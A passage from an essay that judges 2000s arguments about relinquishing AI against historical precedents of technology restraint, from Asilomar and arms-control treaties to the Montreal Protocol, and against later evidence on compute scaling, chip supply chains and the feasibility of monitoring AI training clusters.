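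He still thought the analysts had been much too certain. They had interpreted ambiguous reports according to what they already believed about Saddam, then treated those reports as independent confirmation. They had also given too little thought to evidence that should have turned up but had not. He thought better work would have made them less confident but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion. He also criticised the inquiries for studying only the failure. If analysts reason the same way when they turn out to be right, that reasoning cannot fully explain why they were wrong.

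Jervis's approach applies to the 2000s debate almost unchanged. A fair grader would compare Yudkowsky's judgment that halting a technology tends to require an impossible strategy with the other judgments available in 2008, including Joy's. Because the writers reasoned about nanotechnology and AI in much the same way, the grader can also check whether a habit of reasoning that looks like a blunder for AI looks like good sense for nanotechnology, where the machines they discussed have not been built.

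### Four verdicts

These methods can lead to four criticisms or findings about an old argument. The case of the Oregon warden, with some invented details, helps tell them apart.

- **The inference was faulty.** The conclusion does not follow, even if the premises are true. Suppose Cupp had reasoned that most prisoners come back from their passes, and that there was therefore no risk in releasing Bowles.
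- **A premise contradicted evidence available then.** Suppose Cupp had believed that Bowles had never tried to escape, while the file on his desk recorded an attempt.
- **A premise was reasonable and later proved false.** Suppose Cupp had expected Bowles to return because of his good behaviour, and nothing in the file distinguished him from the many prisoners who did return.
- **The confidence exceeded the evidence.** Suppose Cupp had assured the governor that Bowles was certain to come back, when the file justified only "probably".

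Only the third verdict depends on the outcome, and it does not criticize the person who relied on the premise. A grader can reach the other three using documents from the time, and the second requires a document older than the text being judged. One argument can receive several verdicts. On Jervis's account, the intelligence on Iraq receives the third and the fourth.

The verdicts also apply to forecasts that came true. The world has so far not agreed to relinquish AI, as More predicted, but he could still have reasoned badly or stated his prediction too confidently. The verdicts do not apply to his value judgment that mere survival is spiritually inadequate.

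## What evidence about restraining a technology was available in the 2000s?

The evidence on whether relinquishment could work is the record of earlier attempts to restrain a technology. That record was already long when Joy's essay appeared, and it grew over the decade. By 2008 Yudkowsky could also draw on Libya's surrender of its nuclear programme and North Korea's first nuclear test, which both happened after More wrote in 2000. A grader can learn about these events from later accounts, as long as the events themselves were public when the dismissal was written.

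### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes, until someone had assessed the hazards. The committee had no power to enforce its request. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with guidelines. Most work then resumed, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms as one example. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar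 rules a condition of its grants.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that all scientists observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim rests on the absence of known violations in a small field whose members followed each other's work closely.

Asilomar only partly supports Joy's case. Berg's committee stopped work because of a suspected danger, before anyone had been hurt, the kind of stop Dertouzos thought premature in 2000. But the scientists gave up very little. They paused for less than a year, in a field with hardly any commercial products yet, and most of them then went back to work.

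The precedent did come up in the debate. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) pointed out that the Foresight Institute had followed the NIH's example in its nanotechnology guidelines. They thought such guidelines could work because competition and collaboration connect laboratories so closely that people are "looking over each other's shoulders all the time".

### Biological and chemical weapons

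President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, a decision Joy (2000) called "a shining example of relinquishment". Joy attributed it to self-interest, because the weapons would take enormous effort to create but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states agreed never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.

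The convention provided for no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped draft the convention but then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, published a memoir in 1999, the year before Joy's essay.

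Joy did not mention the Soviet programme when he recommended this precedent. In 2000 there was also no verification regime in operation for him to copy, only a negotiation, under way since 1995, over a protocol that would add declarations and visits to the convention. The Register (2000), a British technology news site, wrote on 17 March that Joy's suggestion of such a regime "does not seem to be very practical". In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, partly because it thought visits would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. Joy had foreseen the conflict with proprietary information but expected governments to find a way round it.

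The case is still awkward for the dismissers. A great power gave up a whole class of weapons on its own, without first getting worldwide agreement, and so far as anyone has shown, it did not go back to them.

Joy had a better model in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Members declare their stocks and destroy them under supervision. Inspectors from an organisation in The Hague visit military sites and civilian plants that handle listed chemicals. Private companies in an industry with both civilian and military uses were therefore already admitting international inspectors when More called relinquishment unworkable. By 2010 nearly every state had joined, though Syria, Egypt and North Korea had not. The United States and Russia had missed their 2007 deadline for destroying their stocks but were still destroying them.

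It is harder to say how much temptation these states resisted. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts listed biological and chemical weapons among the technologies that people have held back out of caution or ethical concern, but added that "maybe these just aren't useful". If generals thought nerve gas was a poor weapon, its abolition is weak evidence that states would give up something they badly wanted.

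### Nuclear weapons

The dismissers relied on the precedent of nuclear weapons. In his Extropy Institute essay, More cited only the failure to stop them from spreading. They did spread, with the first five nuclear powers testing bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and India and Pakistan carrying out a series of tests in 1998. Joy also reported much of this history. He described the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international agency, and the Baruch Plan that grew out of it. Citing the historian Richard Rhodes, he wrote that Bernard Baruch's insistence on sanctions may have doomed the plan, though Stalin would almost certainly have refused it anyway.

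Later scholars have mostly agreed with More about the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work, finds that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the plan. More's reading was therefore a common one, but it covered only part of the record.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. When More wrote, eight had them, including Israel, which has never confirmed it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb had promised not to acquire it and accepted international inspection of their nuclear material. South Africa had announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its small arsenal. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent to Russia the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

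Inspection had also failed badly at least once. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. In 2003 Libya gave up its programme and North Korea left the treaty, and in 2006 North Korea tested a bomb. Those who dismissed relinquishment in 2008 and 2010 therefore had new evidence both for and against the possibility of restraint.

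Nuclear test bans had a better record than anyone could have known in 2000. After the treaty of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tested only underground. States agreed on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never taken legal effect. Even so, from the summer of 1998 to the end of 2010 only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky wrote late enough to have known most of that record, but More did not.

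Nuclear tests are also unusually easy to detect. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on special paper filters after the first Soviet test. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw corroborating intelligence.

Some critics rejected the nuclear parallel for a different reason. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had debated Joy in April 2000, argued in *Open the Future* (2004), a paper from the transhumanist think tank the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), that centralised control belonged to the world of Cold War military-industrial complexes. He proposed openness instead. Cascio objected to the choice of model, so evidence that non-proliferation had worked better than More thought would not have answered him.

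### Technologies that people wanted to sell

Because the technologies Joy feared were mainly commercial, precedents from industry are more relevant than treaties on weapons that few companies wanted to make.

The most successful example of restraint was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed at first to halve production by the end of the century and later to end it altogether. Poorer countries had until 2010, and a fund helped pay their costs. Governments reported their own figures and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Smugglers sold CFCs on the black market in the 1990s, but total production still collapsed, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

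A talk on a proposed AI treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, though the speaker claims only that people have done similar things before "to some extent". A few large manufacturers made CFCs, and chemists soon found substitutes. The protocol still helped despite some smuggling, which fits Bostrom's 2002 remark on imperfect bans.

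Countries restrained human cloning without a worldwide treaty. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed the cloning of human babies, and a 1998 Council of Europe protocol banned it in the states that joined. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because governments could not agree about cloning embryos for research. Several people claimed to have cloned a baby, but nobody had proved it by 2010. Grace cites cloning and the genetic modification of humans as technologies that countries have barely pursued, without explicit coordination, even though they could make a country more competitive. However, the laws may have prevented very little in the 2000s, mainly because cloning was difficult (most attempts to clone animals failed) but also because few parents wanted a clone.

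Brown and Duguid answered Joy's claim that technology had "no brakes" with the example of genetically modified crops. They wrote that by the late 1990s agricultural biotechnology had seemed unstoppable to both optimists and pessimists. European groups then put legal, political and regulatory obstacles in its way, protesters in India attacked seed companies, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. StarLink, an engineered maize, had earned its maker less than $1 million in licences, but dealing with contaminated crops was costing the firm hundreds of millions. One supporter told the New York Times that food biotechnology was "dead".

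European governments approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, but farmers in the Americas went on planting them. Joy had already reported that more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn contained genes from other species. Public resistance slowed the technology in Europe for years but did not stop it elsewhere. This is evidence against relinquishment as More understood it, and for the view, which Yudkowsky also held, that people can sometimes slow a technology down.

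Brown and Duguid's other example was nuclear power. In 1974 experts predicted that the United States would have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had around 100 and was building no more. Brown and Duguid attributed the gap to several causes, including technical problems, public protest and the interests of gas and coal producers. Their evidence shows that forecasts based on technology alone are unreliable and that valuable technologies can stall, but not that anyone can stall a chosen technology on purpose.

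### Shulman's paper of 2009

In July 2009 Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the Singularity Institute, presented *Arms control and intelligence explosions* at a European conference on computing and philosophy. An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of improvements in which AI systems design better AI systems. Shulman described a dispute between people who wanted regulation to slow AI down and proponents of the Singularity, the transformation such an explosion might bring, who replied that competition between countries would defeat any regulation. Some of these proponents pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. The paper discusses how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons, and therefore how far that comparison holds.

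Shulman and Armstrong (2011) later set out the main differences in an outline for a longer paper, which appeared too late to count against anyone writing in the 2000s. They compared AI with nuclear weapons in three respects:

- **The size of a lead.** A state only a few months ahead could start an intelligence explosion and end up many technological generations ahead of its rivals, perhaps far enough to disarm them safely. The prospect gives states a reason to race, but also a reason to agree not to.
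- **The danger of development itself.** Most of the danger from a bomb comes from using it. An AI might cause a catastrophe by accident while its developers are still building it, and all states would share that risk, including those that took no part.
- **Verification and enforcement.** Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so checking an agreement would require extremely intrusive monitoring of both. A state that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish.

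They concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. They thought an outright ban would seem to require strong evidence of very high risk in the near term. They were more hopeful about agreements that would prevent a race and leave time for careful work. They also suggested that early AI systems might help enforce safety rules later.

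Their outline also sketches a mathematical model of a race in which the risk of disaster depends on the number of competitors, random variation in development time, how much speed a competitor gains by accepting more risk, and how much each competitor cares about safety. In such a model, restraint can vary by degrees, which More had not allowed for in his argument.

The work only partly influenced the institute's official position. The 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues cited Shulman in its list of research worth funding, but it had only one sentence on the prospects of a restrictive treaty. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, later cited the 2009 paper for the point that hidden private AI projects become less likely as government surveillance improves.

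### Lists that others compiled later

The most systematic collections of precedents came after the 2000s. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, for example, gathers cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on them. It excludes technologies that people abandoned because they did not work or cost too much.

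AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated, with dates that help separate early evidence from late.

| Case | Already public by 2010 | Came later |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Cancellation of the Bodega Bay plant in California in 1964; Italian referendum of 1987 | Germany's decision in 2011 to shut its plants |
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | Scientists' reluctance to study it from 1974; the end of that taboo in 2006 | Opposition to experiments since then |
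| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | American ethics rules from 1974 | The case of Covid-19 vaccines, on which the largest estimates of cost depend |

A careful writer in 2008 could have used most of the nuclear power case. The geoengineering case would have been more instructive, because by then the restraint on research had largely broken down. Climate scientists had kept to an informal norm against such research for about three decades. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued* (2023), a prestigious colleague, the editor of a major climate journal, broke that norm, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. Deployment has still not followed, so the norm against use was evidently stronger than the norm against research.

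AI Impacts acknowledges that although society as a whole might gain billions or trillions of dollars from these technologies, it is often unclear whether any particular company or government could have captured the money. If none could, nobody had much temptation to resist, which weakens the cases as evidence of restraint. The group also suspects that social norms explain much of the restraint, and gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as its best example of a government secretly ignoring such a norm.

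### Which cases to count

None of these lists gives a base rate, the share of attempts at restraint that succeed. As Yudkowsky had warned, history books give more attention to the movements that succeeded, so anyone who reasons from Asilomar and Montreal will be too optimistic.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, described a bias in the other direction in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People easily remember new weapons and broken treaties, but a weapon that nobody built becomes obscure. Even people who know of such a case tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive "death dust", and Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb. Most of these cases date from the Cold War, so they too were part of the evidence available in the 2000s, though few people outside military history would have known about them in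 2000.

Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger. Michael Krepon, a veteran arms control analyst, described the difficulty from a practitioner's perspective, writing that victories in his field are "rarely decisive" (Krepon (2011)). He quoted the journalist John McPhee on an Icelandic town that had fought off a lava flow, where nobody could say how much of its success was luck.

The choice of unit matters as much as the missing cases, as nuclear weapons show. Maas counts about 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered. Ten states, including South Africa, had built a bomb by 2010. If his count is right, roughly 70 percent of the programmes stopped short of a weapon, which looks like impressive restraint. But if the question is whether the whole world went without the bomb, restraint failed in 1945, or at the latest in 1949. Judging by the whole world, as More did, is right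 for a technology that a single owner could use to destroy everyone. Counting programmes is better for judging a policy that aims to reduce the number of owners or to gain time.

The evidence also depends on which technologies AI is compared with. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that AI resembles cryptography, because both consist of algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. The cryptography precedent was recent when Joy wrote. The US government had restricted exports of strong encryption software for years while copies spread over the internet, and it relaxed most of the rules in January 2000. Someone who classed AI with software would have had good reason to be pessimistic about restraint.

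Another possible class is technologies that offered a decisive military advantage but that states gave up to avoid a risk of global catastrophe. Shulman and Armstrong thought history offered very little evidence about this. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. Joy gave the revised estimate as three in a million. The leaders of the Manhattan Project went ahead, but we can't infer from a decision made at such low odds what they would have done if the odds had been one in ten.

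### AI beside the successes

Restraint had worked best when violations left physical traces, when people gave up little of commercial value, or when a few violators could not undo the benefit. The table compares the main cases on these points and includes AI as a well-informed writer of the 2000s would have seen it.

| Technology | What could reveal a violation | Commercial value given up | Could one violator defeat the purpose? |
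|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Publications and colleagues | Little at that stage | Only if an organism escaped and spread |
| Biological weapons | Very little without inspection | Little | Possibly, with a contagious agent |
| Chemical weapons | Precursor chemicals, plants, stockpiles | Little, as industry carried on | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Special materials, large plants, tests | Little, as power reactors were still allowed | No, because of deterrence |
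| CFCs | Factories, sales, air samples | Large, but with substitutes | No |
| Human cloning | A child whose DNA matched someone else's | Small | No |
| Modified crops in Europe | Tests of seed and food | Large | No |
| AI | Researchers and ordinary computers | Very large | Yes, if a single AI could cause a catastrophe |

Biological weapons are the closest match to AI in the first column, and they are also the case where a major power cheated on the largest scale. Joy himself had acknowledged most of the obstacles to verifying compliance, so he and his critics disagreed mainly about whether inspectors could overcome them.

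Maas's Verfassungsblog essay adds features that helped states hold back on their own, such as a long and uncertain path to useful results, no profitable products along the way, and control by a single institution. Maas finds these features absent or weaker in AI. In the 2000s, AI research already produced useful software at every stage, and companies and universities in many countries shared the work. The field had come closest to a halt in the early 1990s, when the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. That decision slowed one line of research without any agreement about danger, so it shows only that a large funder could change the pace.

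## Was the turn to compute-heavy AI foreseeable, and does it undo the dismissals?

Writers in the 2000s who compared AI to nuclear weapons or refrigerant gases had some reason to think that inspectors would find nothing to inspect. That opinion followed from the belief that AI researchers were missing an idea that faster computers would not supply. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem", and they reported that most of the field saw the bottleneck in the same place.

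Yudkowsky had argued for this in his chapter on AI risk. He imagined a prototype whose demonstration attracts another $100 million, which buys its builders a thousand times as much supercomputing power. He doubted that this would increase effective intelligence by anything like a thousandfold. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, with six times as much prefrontal cortex, and he thought such modest ratios suggested that software matters more than hardware. He admitted that "mere doubt is not reliable" when nobody can do the calculation.

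A few pages later, he drew a conclusion about regulation with much less hesitation. He could imagine governments controlling a small set of extremely expensive supercomputers, but he would not rely on that to prevent AI, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw materials for AI were "already everywhere", down to people's wristwatches and dishwashers. He compared the situation to a world in which cars and ships ran on uranium before anyone had thought of the chain reaction, so that only missing knowledge protected people from the danger.

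If he was right, a ban has to cover everyone who might have the missing idea. A small group could build dangerous AI on machines it already owned, and nobody could pick it out from the millions of people who use computers for something else. If dangerous AI instead needs machines that only a few organisations can afford, a ban has to bind only those organisations and their suppliers, and a handful of governments could do much of the enforcement. Merkle's 0.01 percent and Kurzweil's underground laboratories depend on the same premise, because they are frightening only if people who ignore a ban can continue their work without equipment that anyone would notice.

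### Signs of scaling before 2010

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, claimed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. His best evidence was thirty years of computer vision. A computer running 1 million instructions per second could follow a white line, one running 10 million could track patches of grey, and one running 100 million could follow a road. By comparing the human retina with vision programs that did similar work and scaling up to the whole brain, he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

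In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) identified a weakness in Moravec's argument. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had instead chosen problems that they thought were limited by knowledge and would not benefit from faster computers. Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's logic, funders should sack most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest.

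Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations have to wait until year 20, when a workstation becomes powerful enough for human-level AI. Ten researchers, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, have enough power by year 14. He did not believe that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error, but he thought Microsoft or some other company might give its researchers far more computing power. Two decades later, Microsoft was paying for much of the computing behind OpenAI's models.

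In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled working out in 1974 that engineers might link a million of the new microprocessors in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, if a government treated the project like the Apollo programme. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. By the end of the 1970s Moravec had concluded that nobody would pay for an AI Apollo project, and by 1998 he thought it unlikely that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of humans were available.

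So the man who believed most firmly in hardware expected everyone to have it on their desk, and so did Kurzweil. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) extended Moore's law far into the century. *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), a post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way, listed his forecasts that the capacity of one human brain would cost $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037. Anyone who accepted these forecasts in the 2000s had a reason to doubt that AI was mainly a software problem, but an even better reason to think a ban was hopeless.

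Nick Bostrom came closer to the modern picture. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he blamed the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s on computers about as powerful as an insect's brain. In a postscript of August 2000, he wrote that the relevant measure was how much computing power one could buy for, say, $100 million, which is roughly how AI companies now plan. But he also thought that backpropagation, which engineers now use to train almost all large AI models, worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and "doesn't scale well". A reader who followed Bostrom would have been right to track computing power but would have expected little from backpropagation.

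Language researchers had more direct evidence, although it concerned narrow tasks. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) at Microsoft trained four learning programs to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Researchers usually trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and all four programs kept improving, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in text. They suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between better algorithms and more data. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) at Google reported that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less.

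Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Singularity Institute cited the Google article in 2010, when they listed enormous datasets, and hardware that makes computation-heavy algorithms feasible, among the advantages that earlier researchers had lacked. They used these points to argue that AI might come sooner than sceptics thought, but did not connect them with the question of who would own the datasets and the hardware.

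Chipmaking was also already concentrating in fewer companies. Moravec mentioned that a new plant cost nearly a billion dollars, and Bostrom put it at over $2 billion. By 2010 the chip designer AMD had spun off its factories, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, did close to half of the world's contract chipmaking. But those factories also made the chips in Yudkowsky's wristwatch and dishwasher, and no government could have restricted their output without stopping the whole electronics industry. To regulate AI through chips, a government would need AI to depend on chips that other people don't buy, and in 2010 it didn't. In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng had shown that graphics chips could train some neural networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor, but they used cards sold for computer games.

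There was also evidence for the software view. In October 2010 Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the institute's 2010 paper, gave a talk in Munich with the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg. Their paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examined the argument that cheap hardware would soon bring human-level AI. In a blog post about the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and vision, but better software often seemed to produce bigger jumps.

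The two men did not settle whether software or hardware was the limit, but they worked out what would follow in either case. If software is the limit, hardware goes on improving while researchers search for the idea, and when they find it there is enough spare computing power to run many copies of the AI at once. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use about as much computing power as any project can afford. Sandberg pictured such a project running on the future counterpart of Google's servers, or of Sequoia, a supercomputer that IBM was then building for the American nuclear weapons laboratories. He also mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law in the software-limited case, and then asked who would want to.

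### What the scaling laws found

For a few years after 2010, events still fit the dismissers' view. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom in neural networks. They trained their network in under a week on two gaming graphics cards. A small group had succeeded with a good idea and cheap machines, as Yudkowsky's chapter would lead one to expect.

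Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* (2018) that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since that 2012 network. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. They recorded each model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. They found that loss falls as a power of the compute used, so multiplying the compute by some factor multiplies the loss by that factor raised to the power of about −0.05.

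The exponent is small, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11 percent. A thousand times, the figure in Yudkowsky's example, cuts it by about 29 percent. A model with a loss of 2.6 typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 7 percent. After a thousandfold increase in compute, its loss is about 1.84 and the probability is about 16 percent.

Yudkowsky was literally right, then, that a thousandfold increase in hardware would not produce a thousandfold increase in performance. But loss does not measure intelligence, and modest improvements in loss came with large changes in what the models could do. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-2, could translate or answer questions after seeing a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. The law was also regular enough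 that a company could train small models, extend the trend line, and estimate how well a model costing a hundred times as much would predict text before paying for it. If progress had depended on new software ideas, as the software view held, investors would have been paying for an idea that might never come.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind corrected the earlier guidance on how to divide compute between parameters and text. In their formula, the loss has a fixed floor, plus one term that shrinks as the model gets more parameters and another that shrinks as it gets more text. The best results for a given amount of compute come from increasing both in about the same proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go on ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Their own model used about the same compute as DeepMind's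 earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, and it performed better. Both laws are curves fitted to experiments, and no theory guarantees that they will continue to hold.

### Where the machines are

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up quite well. A gaming card that Nvidia released in 2022 for $1,599 does about 80 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second, close to his figure for the brain. But he underestimated how much more computation it takes to train an AI than to use one. He expected big factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning and copy the results into cheap machines. Companies now work in roughly this way, but Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take the gaming card more than 7,000 years.

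Companies shorten the computing time by linking huge numbers of specialized chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 such systems. The largest, in March 2025, was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis. It had 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it drew about 300 megawatts, about as much as 250,000 homes. The performance of the leading systems was doubling every nine months, and their power demand every year. Private companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the data, up from 40 percent in 2019. About 75 percent of it was in the United States and 15 percent in China. These shares are rough, because the sample covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

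Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Three companies make almost all of the fast memory that the chips need. China is building a separate supply around Huawei, without ASML's newest machines. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky put Nvidia's market value at $4.5 trillion, the highest of any company, and attributed it to customers wanting more AI chips than Nvidia has to sell.

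In his 2008 chapter, he said people could build dangerous AI without large, visible installations like these. Outsiders can find them. Epoch AI tracks the construction of the biggest sites using satellite images and building permits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium and recommends that states keep reliable track of the high-end ones by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location checks into the chips. But finding a building doesn't show what happens inside it. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector would need access to records or to the chips themselves to tell the difference.

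Yudkowsky has changed his mind about how to restrict AI, and now proposes a treaty under which states would gather the expensive AI chips in a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. He still thinks a ban "has to be effective everywhere", because data centres in Iceland could produce a deadly superintelligence just as well as those anywhere else.

### Ways round the clusters

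How long the bottleneck lasts depends mainly on algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, then at that rate a developer could build it with about 1,600 of the same chips in four years. It would take about 9,300 at the slow end of the range and about 130 at the fast end. Better chips would reduce these numbers further. These estimates quantify Yudkowsky's remark about supercomputers and laptops. The trend matters more to a ban than to a race, because the leading companies keep moving ahead while a legal limit stays fixed and gets cheaper to cross.

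The estimate may not apply to a hidden group. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traced most of the gain to the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so small models have improved much less since 2012 than the usual figure suggests. Researchers also find many improvements by running experiments on large clusters, so a ban that closed the clusters would presumably slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the ban, though nobody has measured by how much.

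Trained models are easier to spread than the means of training them. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, its researchers had put the lag closer to a year, and the estimate depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that a single gaming card could run open models about as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

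People can also copy a leading model cheaply by training a smaller one on its answers, a technique called distillation. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) further trained an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked problems whose solutions came from one of Google's models. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model on competition mathematics. But Alibaba had already paid for the more expensive training of the original model. Gudibande and colleagues (2023) also found, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, that cheap imitations picked up a stronger model's style much better than its knowledge.

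A secretive but well-funded developer could do more. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which rivalled the best American models when it came out in December 2024, on 2,048 chips in about two months. The final run cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier experiments or the purchase of the machines. The table compares these cases.

| What someone wants to do | What it took | Could an outsider notice? |
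|---|---|---|
| Build the largest cluster of early 2025 | 200,000 chips, about 300 megawatts (Colossus) | Yes, from space |
| Train a model close to the leaders | 2,048 chips for two months (DeepSeek-V3) | Perhaps, through chip sales and records |
| Improve an open model by distillation | 16 chips for 26 minutes (s1) | Hardly |
| Run a downloaded model | One gaming card | No |

The old worry therefore applies fully to the bottom two rows. If the best open models already published were dangerous enough, no control over clusters would help, since nobody can recall a file that people have copied. For systems more capable than any that now exist, the top two rows matter more. Open-weight models trail the leaders closely because companies with thousands of chips train them, and distillation needs a stronger model to copy. A ban that stopped large training runs would prevent companies from producing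 either new open-weight models of this kind or stronger models to distill.

Controls on computing hardware would not stop someone from discovering a way to train AI with much less computing power. The human brain learns on about 20 watts, so physics does not rule this out. Yudkowsky's institute evidently takes the possibility seriously. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and would also restrict research into better training methods. The research restriction brings back the problem of policing knowledge, which Joy and his critics were arguing about in 2000.

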